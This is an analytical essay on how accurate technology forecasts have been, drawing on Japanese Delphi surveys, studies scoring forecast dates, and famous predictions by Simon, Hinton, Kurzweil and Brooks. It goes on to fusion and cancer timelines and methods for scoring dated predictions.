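The last column suggests a better explanation. Almost a quarter of topics in the first survey had relatively early dates, compared with 2% in the fifth. When experts name later dates, fewer topics are due by the time of the check, so even accurate forecasts should have a low rate of full realisation.

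The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) later re-examined the 1990s surveys. It covers 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that earlier panels had judged unrealised. Researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, sent unclear cases to a network of experts, and then had specialists review the results. They again found that about 70% had been realised at least in part. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later set includes topics that had already been judged unrealised once.

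Some of the experts' dates were too late. When evaluators checked each of the first five surveys about 20 years later, they found that 20 to 30% of the topics forecast for after the check had already been realised, at least in part. In the fifth survey, 13 topics were more than five years ahead of their dates, though all were only partly realised and some of those verdicts look generous. For example, the panels decided in 2009 that "artificial intelligence technology" imitating the brain's thought process, which the experts had dated to 2017, was already partly realised.

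The clearest example of a forecast that was too late concerns cloning. Experts in the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from somatic cells (ordinary body cells, as opposed to eggs or sperm) in 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep this way. Dolly was born in July 1996, so the technique may already have worked when the experts dated it 18 years ahead. The forecast in the first survey, a quarter of a century earlier, was closer, with a date of 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals.

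Yokoo blames the method, because the median doesn't show that a minority expect something much sooner, and the second round encourages that minority to move towards the group. That is a fair criticism of publishing the median alone, but the Japanese surveys also give the range of years that contains the middle half of the answers. Readers can use the early end of that range to judge how seriously some experts take an early date.

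### Scoring the year

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested dates more directly. They collected forecasts that named a year for a technological event and examined whether accuracy depended on the forecasting method, how far ahead the event was predicted, or any of seven other attributes. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted wait before or after the named year, according to Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. For a forecast made in 2000, an event predicted for 2010 would have to come between 2007 and 2013, and one predicted for 2020 between 2014 and 2026.

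By this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead did, even though the rule allows larger errors for distant forecasts. The 14% excludes forecasts of more than 20 years, which Fye and colleagues left out as outliers.

Only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates, while expert forecasts most often named events that did happen. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. The finding about experts fits the Japanese results, though experts can also raise their success rate by choosing events that are very likely to happen eventually. The finding about quantitative methods needs the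 same caution as Farmer and Lafond's work on costs, because people can extrapolate only where a trend already exists.

William Halal's TechCast project reports much more accurate dates. It asks experts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and Kott and Perconti give its average error as +3/−1 years for forecasts ten years ahead. An error of three years in ten just meets Fye's standard, and most of the ten-year forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored did not meet it. But TechCast evaluated its own forecasts, apparently by asking experts whether technologies had reached the adoption level, and the adoption of an existing product is easier to foresee than an invention.

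### Forecasts with a deadline

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. After the century ended, a panel of technologists and futurists rated the forecasts for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) and judged fewer than half of them good and timely. If "very likely" means at least an 80% chance, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

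About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than about 50%. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising and its costs falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trends.

Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory studied forecasts from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists made 637 assessments of the statements in their own fields. A statement counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and qualified the system through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. The assessors could also give partial credit.

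The average accuracy was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were more accurate. Statements about sensing, command, cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Statements about weapons for targets in direct view, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns, were the least accurate, at 0.50.

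The assessments date from 2018, two years before the deadline, so some statements may have come true after the assessors marked them down. Other features of the study probably raised the score. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague to assess, and the list includes safe negative predictions, such as that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. They also did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that nobody had predicted. They call this perhaps the more profound limitation, since failing to foresee a weapon can hurt an army as much as expecting one that never arrives.

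They take the result as evidence that long-term technology forecasts "can be quite accurate", and contrast it with Fye's 14%. The contrast is misleading because the two studies define success differently. Their study counts a forecast as a success even if the technology was predicted for 2020 and arrived in 2005. Under Fye's rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would be a success only if the technology arrived between about 2013 and 2027.

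Kott and Perconti also compare their result with a 30-year study of mental health care, in which forecasters said in 1981 that nine developments would occur and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. This is only modest evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least as well about one time in 20.

### One forecast, several scores

The scoring rule alone can produce most of the difference between these studies. Suppose forecasters publish a median date 12 years ahead, and their probability distributions are perfectly calibrated lognormal curves like those in the first section. The table gives the chance that such a date counts as a success under each of five rules.

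| What counts as a success | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 1.0 | Sigma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens within six months of the date | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| It happens within 30% of the predicted wait (Fye's rule) | 46% | 24% | 16% |
| It happens by the date | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| It has happened when someone checks after 20 years | 85% | 70% | 63% |
| It has happened when someone checks after 40 years | 99% | 89% | 79% |

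With a sigma of 1, the success rate of the same honest forecast ranges from 3% to 89%. The third row also shows why success rates for "by" forecasts are easy to misread. A 50% success rate is exactly right if the dates were medians, but terrible if the forecaster called arrival by those dates very likely.

In the table's terms, Fye's 14% success rate for long-range forecasts would correspond to a sigma of about 1.75 if those forecasts were unbiased medians for events that were all bound to happen. The 80% interval around a date 12 years away would then run from about 15 months to 113 years. This is only a rough guide, because the real forecasts surely included some biased dates and some events that will never happen. But it suggests that a forecaster who names a date more than a decade ahead, without a well-tested trend, should usually give a very wide interval.

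Accuracy also depends on how partly correct forecasts are scored. Kott and Perconti's results give an accuracy of 73% if a statement must earn more than half credit, 81% if half is enough, and 89% if it only has to point to a field where researchers have made significant advances and are still investing. The last standard may suit someone deciding which research to fund, and the US National Academies similarly hold that a technology forecast can be successful without being accurate. Pointing to a promising field is not enough, though, for someone estimating when a machine will work. Partial credit matters even more in Japan's fifth survey, where 58% of the topics were partly realised at the 20-year check. Counting only fully realised topics lowers the success rate from 68% to 10%.

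Vague wording makes it hard to avoid counting some forecasts as partly correct. Forecasters often describe both a function and the technology that will provide it, and only the function arrives. In 1992 Japanese experts expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to reach almost every country by 2004. The panels judging the forecasts classed this one as unrealised because another technology had taken its place. Yet they counted earlier forecasts about booking travel and exchanging information over networks as realised because of the internet, though none of those forecasts had named it.

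Assessors can also score the same statement differently. When eight of Kott and Perconti's experts considered whether a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six gave full credit, one gave 0.7 and one gave none. Kott and Perconti had already simplified many statements, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a plain claim that the technology would exist. This made the statements easier to score, but it removed the forecasters' own doubts, so the results can't be used to judge whether those doubts were justified. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises a related study in which Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, warned against forecasts without dates, measurable quantities or testable events.

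Forecasters also tend to rate their own predictions generously. The futurist's blog Hinesight puts its writer and his colleagues at about 67% accuracy, and notes that Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own predictions, with only 3% wrong. Its writer found Albright's result, which came from an outside panel, sobering.

The studies cover different subjects, and the choice of topics largely determines how difficult the test is. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they thought very likely, while the Japanese surveys deliberately included ambitious topics and sometimes rival technologies that could not all succeed. Forecasts about computing did relatively well in every study. In the Japanese surveys, information technology had a high rate of full realisation, while transport and energy had low rates overall. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate but could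 not explain why. Albright attributed the success of computing forecasts to steady trends. That is plausible for the speed and price of computers, but it doesn't carry over to human-level AI, because the threshold for it is unknown.

### Early and late errors

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. This is the best evidence here against the idea that technology forecasters generally name dates too early. But the early and late errors may differ in size, because a date 20 years ahead can be at most 20 years too late but can be too early by any amount.

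The studies of forecasts for 2000 and 2020 can't show whether forecasters tend to choose dates that are too early, because they generally don't count a date that was too late as an error. If Kahn and Wiener expected an innovation near the end of the century and it appeared in 1970, Albright's panel could still count it as a success. Nearly all the failures in such a study are therefore innovations that came later than forecast or never came, so forecasters look biased towards early dates even when many of their other dates were too late.

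The Japanese surveys capture only some late errors because of censoring, which means that some forecasts cannot be scored yet. If the experts dated a topic to 2018 and it had not come about by the 2009 check, it might still have arrived in 2012, in 2018 or never. If we accept the panels' generous definition of "partly realised", the 20 to 30% of later-dated topics that had already come about is therefore a minimum for the share whose dates were too late.

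Whether forecasts were too early or too late depended heavily on the field. The fifth survey included 46 life-science topics dated after 2010, and the panels judged 29 of them (63%) at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, where many topics also had distant dates, only one or two had arrived early. Yokoo suggests that life science allows more sudden breakthroughs, which Delphi surveys predict badly. Energy and transport projects need large investments and long planning, and the panels often named cost as the obstacle. Some medical forecasts were also too early, and successive surveys postponed the expected date for a way to stop cancer from spreading.

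These results don't support adding the same number of years to every expert's date. Adding ten years to every date in the fifth survey might have improved some of the energy forecasts, but it would have made those 29 life-science forecasts worse.

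## Which confident dates failed, and in which direction?

Arguments about technology dates usually draw on a few famous failures rather than on surveys of thousands of topics. People who think a date is too early cite Herbert Simon, who predicted that machines would master all human work within twenty years, while those who think it is too late cite Wilbur Wright, who despaired of human flight two years before he achieved it.

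### Dates that were too early

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that "within twenty years" machines would be able to do any work a man can do. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965, which makes the deadline 1985. *This week in The History of AI*, a series of web posts, attributes it to a book Simon published in 1960, which would make it 1980. Both dates were far too early, since no machine can yet do all the work of a plumber or a nurse.

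Simon's confidence came from early success. By 1956 he and Allen Newell had a program that proved theorems in logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describes a 1957 speech in which they predicted, among other things, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years late. Their programs handled problems with a few exact rules, unlike most human work.

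In a 1960 essay imagining the companies of 1985, Simon wrote that people kept their greatest advantage in flexible problem solving, in using their senses and hands, and in walking over rough ground. Langlois (2002), who discusses the essay in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks its predictions hold up remarkably well. Simon only had to compare people and machines task by task to predict how they would divide the work. But to predict when machines would do everything, he had to know how long the hardest tasks would take to automate, and his programs gave him no evidence about that.

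In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, which people who quote him often leave out. Hinton knew that neural networks had been improving quickly at recognising images since 2012, when he and two of his students won a leading contest by a wide margin. But radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and a network that detects one disease well in a study may do worse on another hospital's scans. The Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

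Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His narrower claim is hard to judge because he didn't say which images or how much better. His advice about training would have been bad even if he had been right about image analysis, because hospitals still needed people for the rest of the job.

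Car companies made more specific promises. In August 2016 Ford said its fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel or pedals, would carry ride-hailing passengers in 2021. That October, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks compiled a list of twenty such predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none has come true, even late, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

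The executives had seen cars drive themselves for long stretches on public roads, but they underestimated how much work remained on rare situations. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as stop signs but sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and these arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Many cars stood still and blocked intersections.

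Brooks presents the list as a reminder of the hype, so zero out of eighteen isn't a success rate for the whole industry. The result also depends on the threshold for success. Waymo was selling rides with nobody in the driver's seat in five American cities by the end of 2025, so an executive who had promised only that by then would have been right.

### Dates that were too late

In a speech in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew in December 1903. The fifty-year figure comes from Wilbur's memory seven years later, and a biography that Orville authorised has him say a thousand years instead. Wilbur based his prediction on a discouraging summer, when their glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel,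 tested some 200 small wings, and found that the published figures were wrong.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine", though he named no year. Newspapers reported his words slightly differently, and some versions tie the remark more closely to the methods he had just described. Those methods involved firing protons at atoms, and nearly all the protons missed. The experiments therefore used far more energy than they released, and Rutherford was right that nobody would get power that way.

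Rutherford didn't foresee a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in *The Times* and soon realised that an atom that absorbed one neutron and released two could set off others without any further supply of energy, but he didn't know of an element that would do this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

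Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, used Rutherford as an example in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which distinguishes two ways of being too pessimistic. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Clarke's examples include scientists who ruled out aeroplanes and space travel even though the necessary physics was already known. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Rutherford's dismissal was a failure of imagination, and so in part was Wright's mistake, although he and his brother could find the missing fact themselves.

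The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Someone can check for a failure of nerve in advance by redoing the calculation and asking whether any known law rules the technology out. Nobody can look up an undiscovered fact, so the only protection against a failure of imagination is to give early dates some probability even when nobody can see how to meet them. But Clarke was explaining why experts wrongly say that something can't be done, and he offers no term for Simon's mistake of assuming that nothing important remained to be discovered.

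Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

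The participants gave their answers before ChatGPT's release. They could have known that a Google language model had just solved half the problems in MATH, a collection of contest questions with short answers. But Olympiad problems require full proofs, and companies had not yet trained models to reason at length before answering. The participants therefore made both of Clarke's errors to some degree, underrating a trend they could see and not allowing enough for methods that nobody had yet developed.

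An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so this result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. They also underestimated progress on three other tests of AI. They gave chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models achieved, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. All four depend on progress in the same kind of model, though, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

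The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity as $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. As in the Japanese surveys, the direction of the errors depended on the field.

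The Olympiad result was less surprising by the time it came. In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system came within a point of gold, but Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted just before the 2025 contest that no system had yet reached it. The median date from 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* is November 2025. That question set a stricter threshold, because the model had to be open to the public.

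### Kurzweil's predictions

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted what life would be like in 2009 and 2019, among other years. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated 172 of the predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% and 57%.

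Kurzweil's own counts were far higher. He counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one version and 127 of 147, or 86%, in another. The 86% includes 12 predictions that he called only essentially correct, which the 78% mentioned earlier leaves out.

Some of the gap comes from how people divide the text into predictions. If four statements all depend on a technology that never arrived, a critic can count four failures, while the author may count one. Splitting can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil expected "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel by 2009, with local roads still mostly conventional. The volunteers rated these as two predictions, so a volunteer who marked the bold one false could still mark the safe one true. Vague words also allow disagreement, since it isn't clear how many people must own a device before it is "typical". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*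 mainly complains that he is hard to pin down.

Kurzweil did worse with his predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and gives the result as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, with the volunteers undecided about the rest. Five statements were rejected by every volunteer who rated them. These mostly concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

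Most of Kurzweil's errors were dates that were too early, but the ratings don't measure how early. Volunteers judged his predictions against the world in 2019, so one that came true a year later counted as false. He had expected most meetings and teaching to be remote by 2019. That was false then, but arguably became true in 2020 because of the pandemic, which was unrelated to his reasons. If he was right about the technologies and wrong only about how soon they would arrive, his predictions for 2019 should score higher when someone rates them again in 2029 or 2039.

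Armstrong calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, because even 30% correct is much better than chance for such specific claims, but says his self-assessment is very poor. The criticism is better supported than the praise, because nobody asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things, which leaves no baseline for judging how hard his predictions were. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Kurzweil as one of five case studies and concludes that experts are generally overconfident.

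### Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many readers considered his dates very late. He used three labels: "NET" (no earlier than) a year, "BY" a year, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime), which he defined as not before 2050. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his latest scorecard, from the middle of 2026, settles seven more dates and leaves 19 predictions open, none of them due before 2030.

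Many of the late dates have held. Brooks said electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and some readers took offence at his pessimism. Electric cars' share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He said driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the largest American cities before 2028, and Waymo expected to reach ten during 2026. He also said robots would not help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028, and no one has yet reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one such task.

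When Brooks predicted that something would happen by a given year, he was sometimes too optimistic. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies stopped flying in 2024 to build new vehicles and the other paused its programme in January 2026. He also expected conversational agents with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and now says that was too early. Brooks says he was "a little too optimistic" overall.

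That verdict is compatible with Brooks's good record because of how he labelled his dates. His tables contain 36 "no earlier than" dates, six "not in my lifetime" and only ten "by" dates. Four in five of his labelled dates can therefore fail only if a technology arrives sooner than he said, and they still count as correct if it arrives decades later or never. Brooks says that robot care for the elderly is "much, much further away" than 2028. A good score on such dates shows that he resisted the hype of 2018, but not that he knew when anything would happen.

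The clearest case of a date that was too late is Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis. He said no major American city would have a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", about eight years ahead of his date. He hedged on whether it counts, because remote workers help the cars and the cars don't stop everywhere a human driver would.

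The hedge has some merit, since in 2018 most people took "driverless" to mean the car needed no human help. But in the 2026 scorecard, Brooks relaxes the threshold for the 50-city prediction to include taxis with remote helpers. That makes the prediction harder for him to win, though he still expects to win it. If he applied the same threshold to San Francisco, the 2032 date would be a clear failure.

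He also scored one prediction generously. He had said that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. They did become the next big thing in 2023, but they are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge would leave the prediction open.

### What a list of failures leaves out

People remember forecasts that failed spectacularly. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several computer scientists that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, though the program won one game and drew another. Few people cite Levy when arguing about late dates, because he was right. Other forecasts never become public. In 2018, Brooks nearly included a prediction of when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the subject. Muehlhauser (2019),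 in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for fuller records and found it hard to learn much from them either, partly because forecasters had worded their claims too vaguely to judge.

Even with a complete and precisely worded list of forecasts, counting successes too soon would be misleading because some of the predicted dates haven't arrived, a problem called censoring. By the end of 2026, every forecast made in 2006 for 2016 can be scored. A forecast made that year for 2046 can't have succeeded yet, though it has already failed if the event came early.

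Suppose that forecasters in 2006 gave a median date of 2016 for each of 100 technologies and 2046 for each of another 100, and that they were perfectly calibrated. For simplicity, assume that each technology that hasn't arrived has the same chance of arriving every year, 6.7% in the 2016 group and 1.7% in the 2046 group. The table gives the expected results after 20 years. As in the study by Fye and colleagues, a date counts as right if it is off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait.

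| Position at the end of 2026 | Dated 2016 | Dated 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Event came too soon for the date to count | 38 | 29 |
| Event came close enough to count | 21 | 0 |
| Event came too late to count, or still hasn't come | 41 | 0 |
| Cannot be scored yet | 0 | 71 |

Among the settled forecasts, 21% of the 2016 dates and none of the 2046 dates were right. If every open forecast is counted as correct so far, the 2046 dates score 71%. Both comparisons are unfair, since the two sets of forecasts are equally good. The direction of the errors is also misleading, because every settled date in the 2046 group was too late, and no date in that group can count as too early until 2058.

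Scoring yearly probabilities removes most of this distortion. For each year, forecasters state the probability that a technology will arrive if it hasn't already (the hazard rate), so each technology adds one scorable forecast a year until it arrives. In the example, the 2016 group has about 1,120 yearly forecasts and 75 arrivals by the end of 2026, or 6.7% a year. The 2046 group has about 1,705 yearly forecasts and 29 arrivals, or 1.7% a year. Both groups are calibrated, and this can be checked at the end of 2026 instead of in 2046.

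The method can also compare two forecasters who disagree about the same technology. Each forecaster's score is the product of the chances they gave, year by year, to what actually happened. If the technology hasn't arrived after 20 years, a forecaster who gave it a 6.7% chance each year scores 0.933²⁰, or 0.25, and one who gave it 1.7% scores 0.983²⁰, or 0.71. This favours the forecaster who expected a later arrival by about 2.8 to 1. If the technology had arrived in the fifteenth year, the result would have favoured the other forecaster by about 1.9 to 1. Neither result is decisive, so a single famous arrival or delay should change people's trust in a forecaster only moderately.

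Yearly scoring still can't test forecasts for future years, and it works only for people who give probabilities, which Simon, Hinton and Wright did not. Modern tournaments record probabilities, but many of their questions are still unscored. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, could use 69 of 111 questions about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's first results cover 38 of its 172.

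The next group of those questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome was much more likely.

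## Is a date that keeps moving later a bad forecast?

Forecasters often replace a date with a later one before anyone can check it. The best-known case is fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atoms, as happens in the sun. According to an old joke, it is 30 years away and always will be. The joke mocks the forecasters, but a date can also keep moving later because a forecaster is reasoning correctly about something that hasn't happened yet.

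### Forty years of fusion dates

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, checked the joke against 45 texts published between 1985 and 2022. They searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away" and recorded the wait each text predicted, using the midpoint when it gave a range. They separated dates for a demonstration plant, the first to send fusion power to the grid, from dates for the first commercial plant. They say their search was not systematic and may have missed relevant texts.

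Straight lines through the data suggest that the wait shrank by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, but neither trend is statistically significant. Curves fit better, and on them the wait peaked at 29 years in 2006 for a demonstration plant and at 53 years in 2001 for a commercial one. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong, "technically speaking", and that progress towards fusion is accelerating. They quote four waits from the curve for demonstration plants, and the table adds the date each one implies.

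| Year | Expected wait (years) | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The expected date for fusion moved 19 years later in the first decade, nine or ten years later in the second, and not at all in the third. Researchers had stopped postponing the date, which is an improvement, but the wait fell by ten years between 2012 and 2022 only because ten years passed.

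The early figures are also shaky. Only one of the estimates for a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, so the 19.3 years for 1992 depends mostly on the shape of the curve. About a dozen of the 45 texts just repeat some version of the joke. Takeda and colleagues counted these as forecasts, assuming that people who quote a number agree with it. They even entered "50 years" for a 2011 book in which F. F. Chen tried to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away. Their review is reasonable evidence that researchers became gloomier around the turn of the century and more hopeful after 2010, but it can't support the exact years.

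### Did the old dates assume money that never came?

Many fusion researchers say that the early dates depended on funding. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, then the US energy research agency, supports them. It set out five levels of effort, from one at which a practical fusion system "might never be built" to one at which a demonstration reactor might run in about 1990. The reference case, an aggressive programme with limited funds, aimed for 1998. ERDA estimated the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars and warned that the dates also depended on results in physics and engineering.

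Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980, with a demonstration plant due by 2000. According to Stephen Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2005), the government never carried out the law. Dean had chaired the plan's task force, so he had a reason to defend it, but other accounts also describe low budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* records that in 1995 Congress gave fusion 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that budgets followed the price of oil. They rose in the 1970s energy crisis and collapsed in the late 1980s, after which the American programme stagnated for twenty years.

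This is a good defence of ERDA's planners, who said in advance what would happen without the money, but it doesn't show that the money would have let them meet the 1998 date. Three years after the plan, Congress's auditors reported that nobody knew whether fusion would become commercially viable (GAO, 1979).

Fusion projects can also slip after governments have committed to funding them. ITER, an experimental reactor that 35 countries are building in southern France, was originally due to start in the mid-2010s. According to the Turkish news outlet Sözcü's report *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, the start moved to 2025 and then to 2034, partly because engineers found corrosion cracks in a heat shield and had to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe.

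ITER is scheduled to begin full-scale fusion experiments with deuterium and tritium fuel in 2039. Assembly is running almost half a year ahead of schedule, according to a Ukrainian report from October 2026, 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. ITER won't generate electricity. Britain's planned power plant, STEP, was scheduled for 2040 when Takeda and colleagues wrote.

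Companies give earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to show in 2027 that a fusion reaction can release more energy than it takes to sustain it, and to supply electricity in the first half of the 2030s (volny.centrum.cz, *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*, in Czech). Proxima Fusion is aiming for net energy gain in the early 2030s (UA.News, *Proxima aims to launch pilot fusion plant first*). Helion, backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, has the earliest date. It still aims to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028 (UA.News, *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*), though its website no longer promises this.

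*Nuclear Fusion Industry Raises Nearly $4.5 Billion in 2026* (Tomorrow's World Today, 2026) summarises a 2026 industry survey in which 71% of companies expected to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which three in four companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s. The industry's dates have therefore hardly moved in four years, although it now includes more companies and the questions may have differed.

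### Five dates for stopping the spread of cancer

Japan's Delphi surveys provide a more consistent record because experts repeatedly answered roughly the same question. One recurring topic was preventing metastasis, the spread of cancer to other parts of the body. The table gives the dates Yokoo lists and the wait each implies. Three surveys have two dates because experts in medicine and experts in life science each assessed the topic.

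| Survey | Expected date | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2009 | 2023 for the technique, 2032 for general use | 14, 23 |

The threshold varied slightly, because it was practical use in the 1977 and 1992 surveys and development in the two between them. Still, over 32 years, the forecast date for the technique moved 30 years later, from 1993 to 2023. The 2023 date looked early even a few years beforehand, when a working group formed by Cancer Research UK and two partners argued in *A framework for the development of effective anti-metastatic agents* that researchers still needed new strategies for testing such drugs in patients.

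### How fast should a date move?

How far a forecast date should move after a year without success depends on what the forecaster believes about the event. Suppose three forecasters all say, 20 years after research began, that success is 20 years away. One knows the exact date, another thinks the hazard rate is constant, and the third uses Gott's rule, under which the median wait equals the time already spent. The table shows their median dates if success still hasn't come and they learn nothing else.

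| Years since research began | Known date | Constant hazard rate | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Year 40 (20 to go) | Year 40 (20 to go) | Year 40 (20 to go) |
| 30 | Year 40 (10 to go) | Year 50 (20 to go) | Year 60 (30 to go) |
| 40 | Year 40 (due now) | Year 60 (20 to go) | Year 80 (40 to go) |

A known date, such as that of the next solar eclipse, stays put. If it moves, the forecaster made a mistake.

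With a constant hazard rate, the forecast date moves one year later for every year the technology doesn't arrive. In radioactive decay, for example, an atom that has survived for a century is no more likely to decay tomorrow than a new atom of the same kind, so its expected remaining life never gets shorter. The metastasis dates moved later by almost exactly one year per year.

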